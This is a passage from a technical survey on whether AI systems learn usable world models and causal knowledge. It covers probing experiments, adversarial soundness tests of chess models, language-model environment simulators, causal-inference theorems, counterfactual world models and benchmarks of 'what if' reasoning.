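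The evidence for force comes only from probes, so the reply passes the reading test but leaves editing and transfer open. Transfer matters most when someone acts on the system. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine and moves into a new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix points from before and after the burn, while one that calculates force needs only two positions from after it. Liu and colleagues speculate that situations far outside the training data require a mechanism like the force calculation.

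### Chess against an opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours may miss a network's worst errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for those errors deliberately. They call a chess model sound if it outputs a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a model isn't sound.

They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on six collections of games using four training methods. On ordinary tests, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each network then played black against a program designed to provoke an illegal move. On each turn, the program played the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

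None of the 24 networks was sound. One trained on next-token prediction with ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program. Another, trained on 16 million human games, failed in fewer than 40% of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random legal moves. The ordinary tests gave almost no sign of these failures, because a player with an error rate of one in 5,000 would get through 70 moves without a mistake about 99% of the time.

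Many networks also became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so a network that worked from the board alone should not have become unreliable there.

Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from the networks' internal activity. In the networks with the most training data, at most 19% of the illegal moves provoked by one type of attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read. For the other illegal moves, the activity contained enough information to rule out the move, but the network predicted it anyway. Training a network to output the board as well as predict moves made little difference to its soundness.

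This seems to conflict with the Othello-GPT experiments, where editing the internal board did change the moves. But the studies used different games and examined different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, just before the network chooses a move. Earlier layers might have used the board in ways this analysis would miss.

Tests of networks trained as world models from the start are also inconclusive. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested IRIS, which predicts the next image in an Atari game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a probe recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly and the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85, but the ball's height with an R² of only 0.58. Zhang then pushed the network's activity in the directions that the probe had linked to the ball and paddle, and larger pushes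 changed the predictions more. But Zhang didn't measure whether the predicted ball moved to the right place, and reported no comparison with pushes in random directions, so almost any large push might have had a similar effect.

Few people who play chess with a language model will try to trick it into an illegal move. But a planner can seek out a model's errors much as Balogh and Jelasity's attacker does, even when no one intends an attack. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent did this during training.

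### Language models as simulators

Othello-GPT and the orbit network learned from sequences without descriptions in words. Language models can also draw on such descriptions. Li and colleagues, whose experiments with simulated environments showed how much language models gain from records of actions and results, tested this on a wider range of tasks. The table shows how often each model predicted the environment's next response word for word.

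| Environment | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 67% | 77% | 99.9% |
| School science tasks | 49% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 44% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop | 66% | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Qwen2.5-7B is one of the small models that Li and colleagues trained on recorded runs. The zeros for software tools are partly due to exact matching, but on a more lenient measure based on shared words, Claude still scored 13% and the trained model 79%.

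The trained models could simulate more than the particular rooms they had learned from. When Li and colleagues changed the layout of the household environment and added new types of room, agents succeeded about as often in the simulated version as in the real one. In the shop, most of the difficulty came from the huge variety of search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, one agent, GPT-4o, succeeded almost as often by carrying out its plans in the real shop as by acting there directly. Without those results, its plans had worked only 56% as often as acting directly.

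How well the simulator worked also depended on whose behaviour it had learned from. One version for the science tasks was trained only on recordings of GPT-4o. Plans that the weaker GPT-4o-mini made in it succeeded in the original environment about half as often as its direct attempts. When the training data came from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, its plans succeeded 81% as often as its direct attempts. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded at these tasks in any setting, so both figures rest on few successes, but they fit the Push-T results, in which world models trained on expert play did badly in other situations.

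In the most practical test, Li and colleagues examined whether a simulator could prevent mistakes in the online shop, where an agent can't undo a purchase. Agents simulated the checkout first and bought only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 61% to 65% with four checks, its best result, but only to 62% with up to 50. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checking changes the agent's behavior and takes it away from situations the simulator has learned. More checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase.

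These models come closer to a usable world model than Othello-GPT does, because they predict the result of a given action and agents can use that prediction. But the results don't show how well a language model would simulate a company that has no recorded runs to train on.

### Frontier models

The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks and then, through reinforcement learning, on solving problems. The orbit network's failure to discover gravity therefore doesn't show that a frontier model can't apply it.

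Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The instructions called the force strength only an "outcome", and the models had to fill in the other 440 values.

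Someone who thought of gravity could do this with one multiplication and one division. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the outcome is 0.00002908. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728. Multiplying this by the outcome gives about 0.0212, which stays the same throughout the orbit because the masses don't change. At the last position, the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212 / 657, or about 0.0000323.

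Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any of them. All three models could surely have stated that law if asked, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied. But five solar systems are a very small sample, and the result may not hold for newer models.

The editing test is harder to run on frontier models because outsiders can't see or change their internal activity. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the three models, and the full inductive bias probe would have been expensive. Outsiders can ask a model written questions about cause and effect, but the answers alone don't show how the model reached them.

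### A result that would settle the question

The strongest evidence would come from running all three tests on the same frontier model, in a domain where researchers know the rules but the model can't have read about them. They could simulate a company in which a discount raises the renewal rate by ten percentage points for at-risk customers and by five for secure ones, as in the earlier example. They would then train the model to predict the company's records, which would contain clues to a customer's risk, such as late payments, but never state it. Some of the discounts would have to be random so that the model could learn their effects.

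A probe should then be able to read each customer's risk from the model's activity. If the researchers edited that activity from "at risk" to "secure", the predicted benefit of a discount should fall from ten points to five, while random edits of the same size should have no such effect. Finally, they would introduce an action that is not in the records, such as a phone call that helps only at-risk customers, and show the model a few results. The model should predict which other customers a call would help, and do so much better than a copy never trained on the company's records.

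The researchers would also need to use a program to search for customers on whom the model fails, as Balogh and Jelasity did with chess positions. If the model still passed, it would have learned a usable world model of that company through prediction. If it forecast renewals accurately but misjudged the effect of the calls, its forecasts would be a poor guide to action, and LeCun's case for building and training a world model separately would be much stronger.

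## Can AI systems foresee the effects of their actions?

A system may accurately predict which customers are likely to leave and still be wrong about how a discount would affect them. Predicting the effect of an action belongs to the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, intervention, whereas most training data come from the first, observation. Agents can compensate by trying actions and observing the results, and language models can draw on written accounts of other people's experiments. Researchers disagree about how well these methods enable systems to predict the effects of their actions.

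### Why more records may not help

Pearl lists seven tasks that he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives his three levels a mathematical foundation. Under its causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. However many observations someone collects, there will almost always be at least two causal models that fit all of them but predict different effects of an action. The two theories of the discount records, one in which discounts drive customers away and one in which they help, are such a pair. "Almost never" here means that exceptions exist, but a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

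The theorem is about what data can show without further assumptions, and some assumptions are easy to defend. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robot arms, works out when ordinary logs give the correct average effect of an action. The log must include everything that influenced the choice of action, and each action must have some chance of being tried in each situation.

A hidden factor that affects only the outcome doesn't bias the average effect of an action estimated from logged data. Suppose a person steers a robot arm that pushes blocks whose weights aren't logged. If the person can't tell the weights, heavy and light blocks get the same pushes, and the log gives a correct estimate of how far a hard push moves a typical block. But if the person feels the resistance and pushes heavy blocks harder, that estimate will be too low.

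AI agents may therefore learn more safely from their own logs than from human ones. An agent bases its actions on the text and images in its input, all of which its developers can save. An account manager may act partly on a customer's tone of voice, which nobody writes down. But agents have more trouble meeting the requirement that each action be tried, because training tends to make their behaviour more uniform. If an agent always offers at-risk customers a discount, its log contains no evidence of what they would do without one.

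### An error that spreads through linked systems

Many companies want agents to work across several services, such as payments, warehousing and delivery. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) examines how a hidden factor affects such a system.

Suppose staff choose express handling mainly on days when the warehouse is busy, and nobody records how busy it is. Each step on a scale of busyness adds two hours to delivery, and express orders come from days that are 1.5 steps busier than average. If an agent starts choosing express handling on ordinary days, a predictor trained on the old records will overestimate the delivery time by three hours. In this simple case, Song and Cai's theorem gives the extra squared error as

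(γ × μ)² = (2 × 1.5)² = 9

Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, and μ is the difference between the factor's average when people chose the action and its average when the agent imposes it. The formula doesn't include the number of records, so a million more orders would leave the error at 9. Reducing the error requires information that separates acting from observing, such as a record of how busy the warehouse was or a trial that assigns express handling at random.

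The mistake then carries over to the agent's predictions of anything that depends on delivery times. If each hour of delay leads to two calls from customers, the agent will expect six calls too many. But if each hour of delay also triggers automatic updates that prevent 1.5 calls, the net effect is half a call per hour of delay, and the error shrinks to 1.5 calls. Song and Cai's formula adds up the effects along every path between two services, so an error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

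A simulation confirmed the basic effect. As γ increased from 0 to 1, the squared error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The evidence that errors grow along longer chains is weaker. The gap between the two models was 3.39 with one link, 4.12 with four, 3.31 with six and 4.24 with eight.

The proposed remedy, Causal Compose, treats an agent's actions as small experiments. It records what each service did and what changed elsewhere, and looks for changes that repeatedly follow an action in the same direction and after a consistent delay. It uses these patterns to link the services and predict the results of a proposed action. Before the agent acts, Causal Compose checks that the necessary earlier steps have happened, and afterwards it compares the result with the prediction.

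A second theorem estimates how many trials this takes. Suppose there are ten true links, the relevant action happens in half of the trials, and the system detects 80% of the responses. Then 14 trials per link give at least a 95% chance of finding all ten. This guarantee covers only the risk of missing true links. The theorem's rule accepts a link after a single apparent success, so it could also accept false ones.

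Song and Cai tested the method with language-model agents on simulated customer service and household tasks. The table shows how often the agents completed a task.

| Environment | No world model | Model of observed sequences | True causal structure supplied | Causal Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 38.1% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Airline customer service | 18.2% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 39.1% |
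| Household tasks | 41.8% | 37.3% | 42.5% | 49.6% |

In two of the three environments, agents did worse with a model of observed sequences than with no world model. Giving agents the true causal structure helped much less than one might expect, and agents using Causal Compose did better in all three environments. Some of the method's advantage must therefore come from something other than causal knowledge, perhaps from its checks before and after each action. How the information is presented also matters, since in one test on customer service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing the causal information. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

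### Learning how to experiment by reading

Pearl maintains that a system fitted to observed data stays at the bottom level, whatever its training objective. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the main reply, which is that data a system receives passively may still contain experiments. For example, the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who reads the paper instead of running the study.

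They also argue that a system can learn how to find things out. It can copy the way experts first test each variable and then use the results to reach a goal. On a new problem, it runs the same tests to get the missing information itself.

In the first experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, each problem had five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. A network learned only to imitate recordings of this expert. D had no effect on E, even indirectly, in any of the recordings. The researchers then gave the network problems in which D was a main influence on E, and let it act. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlations.

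A follow-up supports part of Pearl's case. Imitation had taught the network how to discover effects, but it still had to intervene on the variables, rather than only observe them, to learn what the effects were in a new problem.

Explanations can also help with confounded data. In another experiment, the object that earned a reward was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied information that the data lacked, though wrong explanations would presumably have steered the networks just as effectively.

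Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. They described a similar game in words and gave the model four worked examples in which a feature such as colour or shape mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment and pick the right object in a game where texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

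These problems were tiny compared with a company's decisions. They had few variables and few possible experiments, and in the five-variable problems no effect fed back into its own cause. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting to learn more robust strategies, which favours today's combination of pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) further supports this by proving that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

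Experiments can be hard to run even when an AI system can design them. An agent that sets prices may correctly plan to test an increase on a random tenth of customers first, but it still needs the company's permission and has to wait months for renewals to see the effect.

### Recalling causes and working them out

A language model that answers a causal question correctly may be repeating an answer from its training data. Thousands of texts state that smoking causes cancer, for example, so the model only has to recall it. But if a company invented a discount scheme last week, nobody has written down its effect, and the model has to infer it.

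Early research looked at both abilities. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) studied language models' knowledge of real-world causes. The CLadder benchmark used formal problems that specified the variables and causal links, so models had to reason from the stated structure. Corr2Cause tested whether models could infer causation from statements about correlation. Lampinen and colleagues discuss critics who argued that language models merely recite causal knowledge from their training data and should not be expected to generalise. The Chinchilla experiment is a small piece of evidence against that view, because the important feature differed from those in the examples.

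Recall is also more useful than the critics suggest. The hierarchy theorem shows that causal conclusions require an assumption from outside the data, and a model trained on a wide range of text can supply many such assumptions. Given the two-column discount records, it might recall that companies usually give discounts to customers who are about to leave, and request a measure of that risk, avoiding a mistake it could easily make from the records alone. The same general knowledge could mislead it about an unusual company where managers give discounts to their most loyal customers.

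*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on broader questions. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions, mostly about science, technology, history and politics. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Such questions have no single correct answer, so the benchmark assesses the explanation instead of the conclusion.

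Another model, GPT-5.4, splits each response into claims and identifies the causal links between them. The first score is the percentage of those links that the response clearly supports. The second measures how well the response meets a list of requirements for the question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and stating uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

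| Model | Support for causal links | Requirements met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

All six models supported their causal links better on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 on the first and 57.4 on the second. Wang and colleagues also examined weak responses, those with final scores below 60. Unsupported or missing causal steps were the most common fault for every model, appearing in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 70% of DeepSeek's. Some responses also relied on real-world facts that didn't hold in the scenario, for example by assuming that people had smartphones. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and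 in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can foresee the effects of an action. Wang and colleagues state that the scores measure an explanation's coherence, not its truth, and a wrong forecast can have a coherent explanation. The benchmark also can't separate recall from inference, because many questions come from public websites such as Quora and the *xkcd What If* series, and models may have read the answers during training. OpenAI made both the judge and the top-scoring model, although the judge's final scores correlated at 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between people. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

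The test in which reasoning models failed to apply the law of gravity to unlabelled numbers came closer to separating the two abilities.

### Two videos with one difference

Video generators offer a more direct test, since anyone can change one detail of a scene and compare the results. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 319 pairs of prompts, built from real recordings of driving and robot arms. Both prompts in a pair come with the same starting image, taken just before an action begins, and they differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates hard or brakes hard beside a van. The prompts leave out the result, so in this example the model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

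Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two videos on four points:

- The actions must differ as the prompts require.
- The movements must match until the action begins and then diverge in a physically plausible way.
- The backgrounds must stay nearly the same.
- The final states must differ in the right direction.

It agreed with people on 82% of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with each other. The table gives the results for six of the nine models.

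| Model | Videos judged separately | Average of the four paired checks | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |

The best paired score, 51.7%, is an average over four checks, so it doesn't mean that Grok Imagine handled half of the pairs correctly. Even a generator that ignored the change and produced the same video twice would still score 25%, because it would fail three checks but pass the one on backgrounds. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. The last column matters most for a planner because it shows how often the model predicted the right difference between two options.

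Success depended on which detail changed. On average, the models got the difference in outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or extent of an action, 14.2% of those that changed how slippery a surface was, and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes with dramatic visible effects and miss properties that a picture doesn't show, such as mass. The models also had trouble with the order of events, such as whether a car accelerated before or after the car in front did.

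Cai and colleagues emphasise that two convincing videos can still give an incorrect comparison. Of the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, 8.3% had outcomes that did not differ correctly. These failures are dangerous for a planner because it cannot detect them by examining either video alone. They are fairly uncommon, however, and most of the incorrect comparisons involved at least one video with a fault that a separate check could detect.

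The benchmark tests general video generators that receive instructions in words. It doesn't test models such as V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a robot's exact movements. The low scores are evidence against using an ordinary video generator to compare actions, but weaker evidence about world models trained for that purpose.

### Separating a bad decision from bad luck

After an action fails, a company or an engineer often wants to know whether a different action would have succeeded in the same circumstances. This question is at Pearl's third level, and *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows why even perfectly predicting the effects of actions isn't enough to answer it.

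For example, suppose hidden luck U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and action A produces the result U. In one world, action B also produces U. In another, B produces 1 − U, so luck that helps A hurts B. In both worlds, each action produces every result from 0 to 1 equally often, so we can't distinguish the worlds through any number of trials if each trial uses only one action. But suppose A produces 0.1. In the first world, B would also have produced 0.1, so the result was bad luck. In the second, B would have produced 0.9, so choosing A was a mistake in hindsight.

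A more powerful generative model doesn't help. It might represent luck as an internal random number, infer which number explains the result of A, and reuse it for B. But training doesn't determine which number under B corresponds to the same luck, because someone could relabel the numbers for one action without changing any of the model's ordinary predictions.

Yang and colleagues point out that the usual data determine the average benefit of switching actions but not how often a switch does harm. In the renewals example, therefore, even a randomised trial couldn't show how many customers a discount put off.

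*Counterfactual World Models* gets around the problem for some physical systems by adding an assumption. Suppose a boat sets a course while a hidden current pushes it. A standard JEPA, which predicts encodings of images, can only predict where the boat will end up on average over possible currents. Once the boat has moved, the gap between the prediction and the actual result reveals what the current did. The correction adds that gap to the prediction for another course:

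ẑ(a′) = z_observed + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Here a is the action taken, a′ is the alternative and μ is the model's ordinary prediction. Suppose the model expects a boat heading north to reach (0, 10) and one heading east to reach (10, 0). The boat heads north and arrives at (3, 9), so the current has pushed it by (3, −1). Adding that push to the prediction for heading east gives an estimate of (13, −1). The correction needs two predictions from the existing model and no further training.

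It is exact if the current pushes the boat equally on either course. In reality, a boat that heads east enters different water, but over a short time it doesn't move far enough for this to matter much. When the action and the disturbance act as separate, smooth forces, halving the time step cuts the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter. The paper also proves that, without more information, no method can improve on this rate in every such system.

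The paper's experiments used simulated scenes with hidden disturbances, including a robot hand, a ball on a string and a container of liquid. The researchers kept existing image encoders fixed and trained a predictor on ordinary recordings, which show only one action per event. The simulator could replay each event with the same disturbance and a different action, which showed what would have happened. They measured counterfactual R², the share of the variation in these true outcomes that a prediction explains.

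| Prediction | Counterfactual R² on four simulators |
|---|---|
| Standard world model | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaging over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Corrected model, using image encodings | 73–94% |
| Corrected model, using positions and angles read from the encodings | 86–96% |

The highest figures require labelled images to train the part that reads positions and angles. When the researchers substituted the observed result of a different disturbance, R² fell to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement comes from information about the specific event. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the corrected model needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

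The corrected model receives the result of the action taken, which isn't available when choosing that action, so the rise from 38–46% to 86–96% doesn't mean that the system became better at foresight. The correction helps with the next attempt if the circumstances persist. In one test, a planner looked back at an event that had just occurred and had to find the action that would have reached a goal. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and 9–25% without it. The correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51% when a single fault lasted through three consecutive steps, but made little difference when the disturbance changed at every step.

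The correction fails when a disturbance multiplies the action instead of adding to it. Suppose a motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement on average, but a worn one delivers 50%. When commanded to move 10 units, the worn motor moves 5, which is 3 fewer than expected. For a command of 2, the correction subtracts the same 3 and predicts 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, a backwards movement, but the motor actually moves 1. In experiments with this kind of fault, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. The correction also failed when a small change in an action decided whether two objects touched. Many business outcomes are similarly abrupt, such as whether a customer renews or leaves.

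The experiments avoided confounding by choosing the recorded actions at random. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it would introduce the same confounding as the account managers, and the prediction μ itself would be wrong. The correction can recover what happened in one event only once the average effects of the actions are known.

### Forecasting experiments before they happen

A convincing test of foresight would prevent an AI system from succeeding by recalling answers. Researchers could simulate several hundred companies with invented products and actions, where each action helps half of the companies and harms the rest. A hidden factor would influence both the recorded choices and the results, so that the records would be equally consistent with an action helping or harming a company.

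The researchers would first give a model only the records. The right response would be that the records don't settle the effect, and it would identify an experiment that would. A model that gave confident forecasts would be wrong about half the time. The researchers would then add reports of a few experiments by the company's staff, or let the model try actions on a limited number of customers. If it predicted effects accurately from the reports, that would support the laboratories' expectation that models can learn about cause and effect from text. If it succeeded only after acting, that would support Silver and Sutton's emphasis on experience. If it failed both times while a system with an explicit causal model succeeded on the same evidence, the case for building causal models separately would be strong.

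Companies could provide a second test. Many already assign prices, discounts or web pages at random and measure the results. Researchers could record a model's forecasts before each trial ends, then compare them with forecasts from the company's staff and from a predictor fitted to old records. The trials would have to be new and unpublished, and the obvious guess should be wrong in many of them.

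## What long-range goals require, and how goal-directed present systems are

To find out whether a system has a world model, we can test its predictions or work out whether its abilities require one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world, because an agent can observe the world itself and react. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind set limits on this idea, one for agents that can reach many different goals and the other for agents that make good decisions after their environment changes.

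### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a particular state. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

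The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would get the machine fixed or find help 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

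### Reading a world model from choices

The proof relies on goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action will succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds in gripping a certain box 40% of the time. A researcher gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then grip the box at most nine times in 25 attempts, or press a green button and then grip it more than nine times. The robot must use the same movement in every attempt, so it can't fail on purpose.

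The chance of at most nine successes is 42%, and the chance of more than nine is 58%, so a perfect robot presses green. If the researcher raises the limit to ten, the chances become 59% and 41%, and the robot presses red. The switch happens at ten out of 25, or 40%, which is the true probability. The researcher only needs to see which button the robot presses first. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the researcher can recover the whole transition function.

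An imperfect robot also gives useful answers. With a failure rate of 10%, it can't press red when the limit is nine, because red would have a 42% chance of success and the robot needs at least 52%. With a failure rate of 30%, it could switch at nine, ten or eleven, so the estimate could range from 36% to 44%.

In general, if P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

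|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, and the button press adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 10%.

| True probability | n = 5 | n = 51 | n = 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

An agent must have a good model to handle 250 attempts, but it may handle two with a very poor one. This holds even for agents that usually fail. If an agent's failure rate is at most 90% up to depth 451, its model's error for an outcome with a 50% probability can't exceed 0.105.

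Rare events are an exception. At depth 51, the possible error for an outcome with a 2% probability is about 3 percentage points, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the standard. A company could therefore have an agent that reliably completes long tasks but has never learned about a rare but ruinous accident.

### Recovering the model of a small agent

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then asked each to choose between pairs of goals. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

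| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More training helped at every depth, but increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' mistaken expectations, which more questions could not correct.

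Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The procedure still worked, which suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice. However, these agents used an explicit world model to choose their actions. The experiment shows that an agent's choices alone can reveal such a model, but not that an agent can develop one if it starts without it.

### Agents that care only about the next step

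A second theorem in the same paper covers myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even a perfect myopic agent needs no world model, and its choices cannot be used to narrow down the probability of any single outcome.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. In the renewals example, a discount raises the renewal rate from 65% to 72.5%. An agent that wants only the next renewal would also offer the discount if it raised the rate from 10% to 11%, so we can't infer the actual rates from its choice. An agent with a longer goal, such as keeping a customer for at least three of the next five years, may have to compare many combinations of outcomes, and its choices then depend on the actual rates.

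A myopic agent may still have a world model. V-JEPA 2 planned only one action ahead in its comparison with Cosmos, but it chose that action by predicting the result.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also meet the definition without predicting anything. No real network could store such a table for a complicated environment, but the example shows that the theorem implies little about how an agent works internally.

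Its assumptions are also far from ordinary business. The robot can always return to the box and try again, but a company that loses customers by raising prices can't go back to where it was before. The probabilities must stay fixed, and the agent must see the entire state, which in a business would include a customer's plans to leave.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last of these assumptions and also allows agents that choose at random. The result covers such agents only if their failure rate is below 50%, because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For an outcome with a 50% probability, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the maximum error rises from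 0.105 to about 0.19.

Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states. Once the agent has pressed its button, it can wander at random until it reaches the box, however long that takes, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. It only needs to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent also has to be quick. Businesses usually care about both, so this extension does less to bring the theorem close to practice than its title suggests.

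A third change makes the theorem apply to less capable agents. The original goals are awkward because "at most nine successes in 25 attempts" covers millions of possible sequences. Cifuentes uses goals with two alternatives, such as one success or a run of failures. If an action works 10% of the time, a perfect agent will choose 21 failures in a row (a 10.9% chance) over one success, but one success over 22 failures in a row (9.8%). As before, the probability can be calculated from the point at which the agent switches.

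### New goals and changed environments

An agent that can pursue new goals in a familiar environment may still make bad decisions when the environment changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to handle such changes without further training. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. To judge who is at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

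Their proof also relies on finding the point at which a decision switches. Suppose an AI system decides whether to order a scan, which earns 3 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not. It should order one when the chance of illness is above 25%. Researchers describe imaginary wards to it. In the first series of wards, no patient has been exposed to a certain chemical, but an infection has made an increasing share of them ill. The system starts ordering scans when the infected share reaches one in six. The chance of illness among the other patients must therefore be 10%, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 10% = 25%.

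In the second series there is no infection, but an accident exposes some patients to the chemical. The system starts ordering scans when the exposed share reaches 30%. The chance of illness after exposure must therefore be 60%, since 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. If exposure were only a sign of illness, the accident would not make anyone ill and the system would never start ordering scans, so we can infer the effect of an intervention from its decisions.

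Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, an agent that makes perfect decisions after every such change must have learned a full causal model of what affects its success, including causal links between factors it can't observe. If its decisions are slightly imperfect, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

The theorem requires the agent to handle a very large set of changes, and it covers only decisions that don't influence the environment. This includes ordering a scan, which doesn't change whether the patient is ill, but not offering a discount to change a customer's mind. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such actions, but it currently applies more to diagnosis and forecasting than to planning.

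An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to cope with a new goal. Suppose a company's records show that complaints rise whenever customers use its product less. An agent that can forecast both together for each of its actions has all it needs to pursue any goal involving them. It doesn't need to know whether complaints put people off the product or whether people who have lost interest complain more. But if the company hires a support team that prevents most complaints, the agent can't predict whether use will recover unless it knows which causes which. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two variables that change in the same time step. A transition function predicts them jointly but doesn't show whether one affects the other.

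### What the theorems mean for the three views

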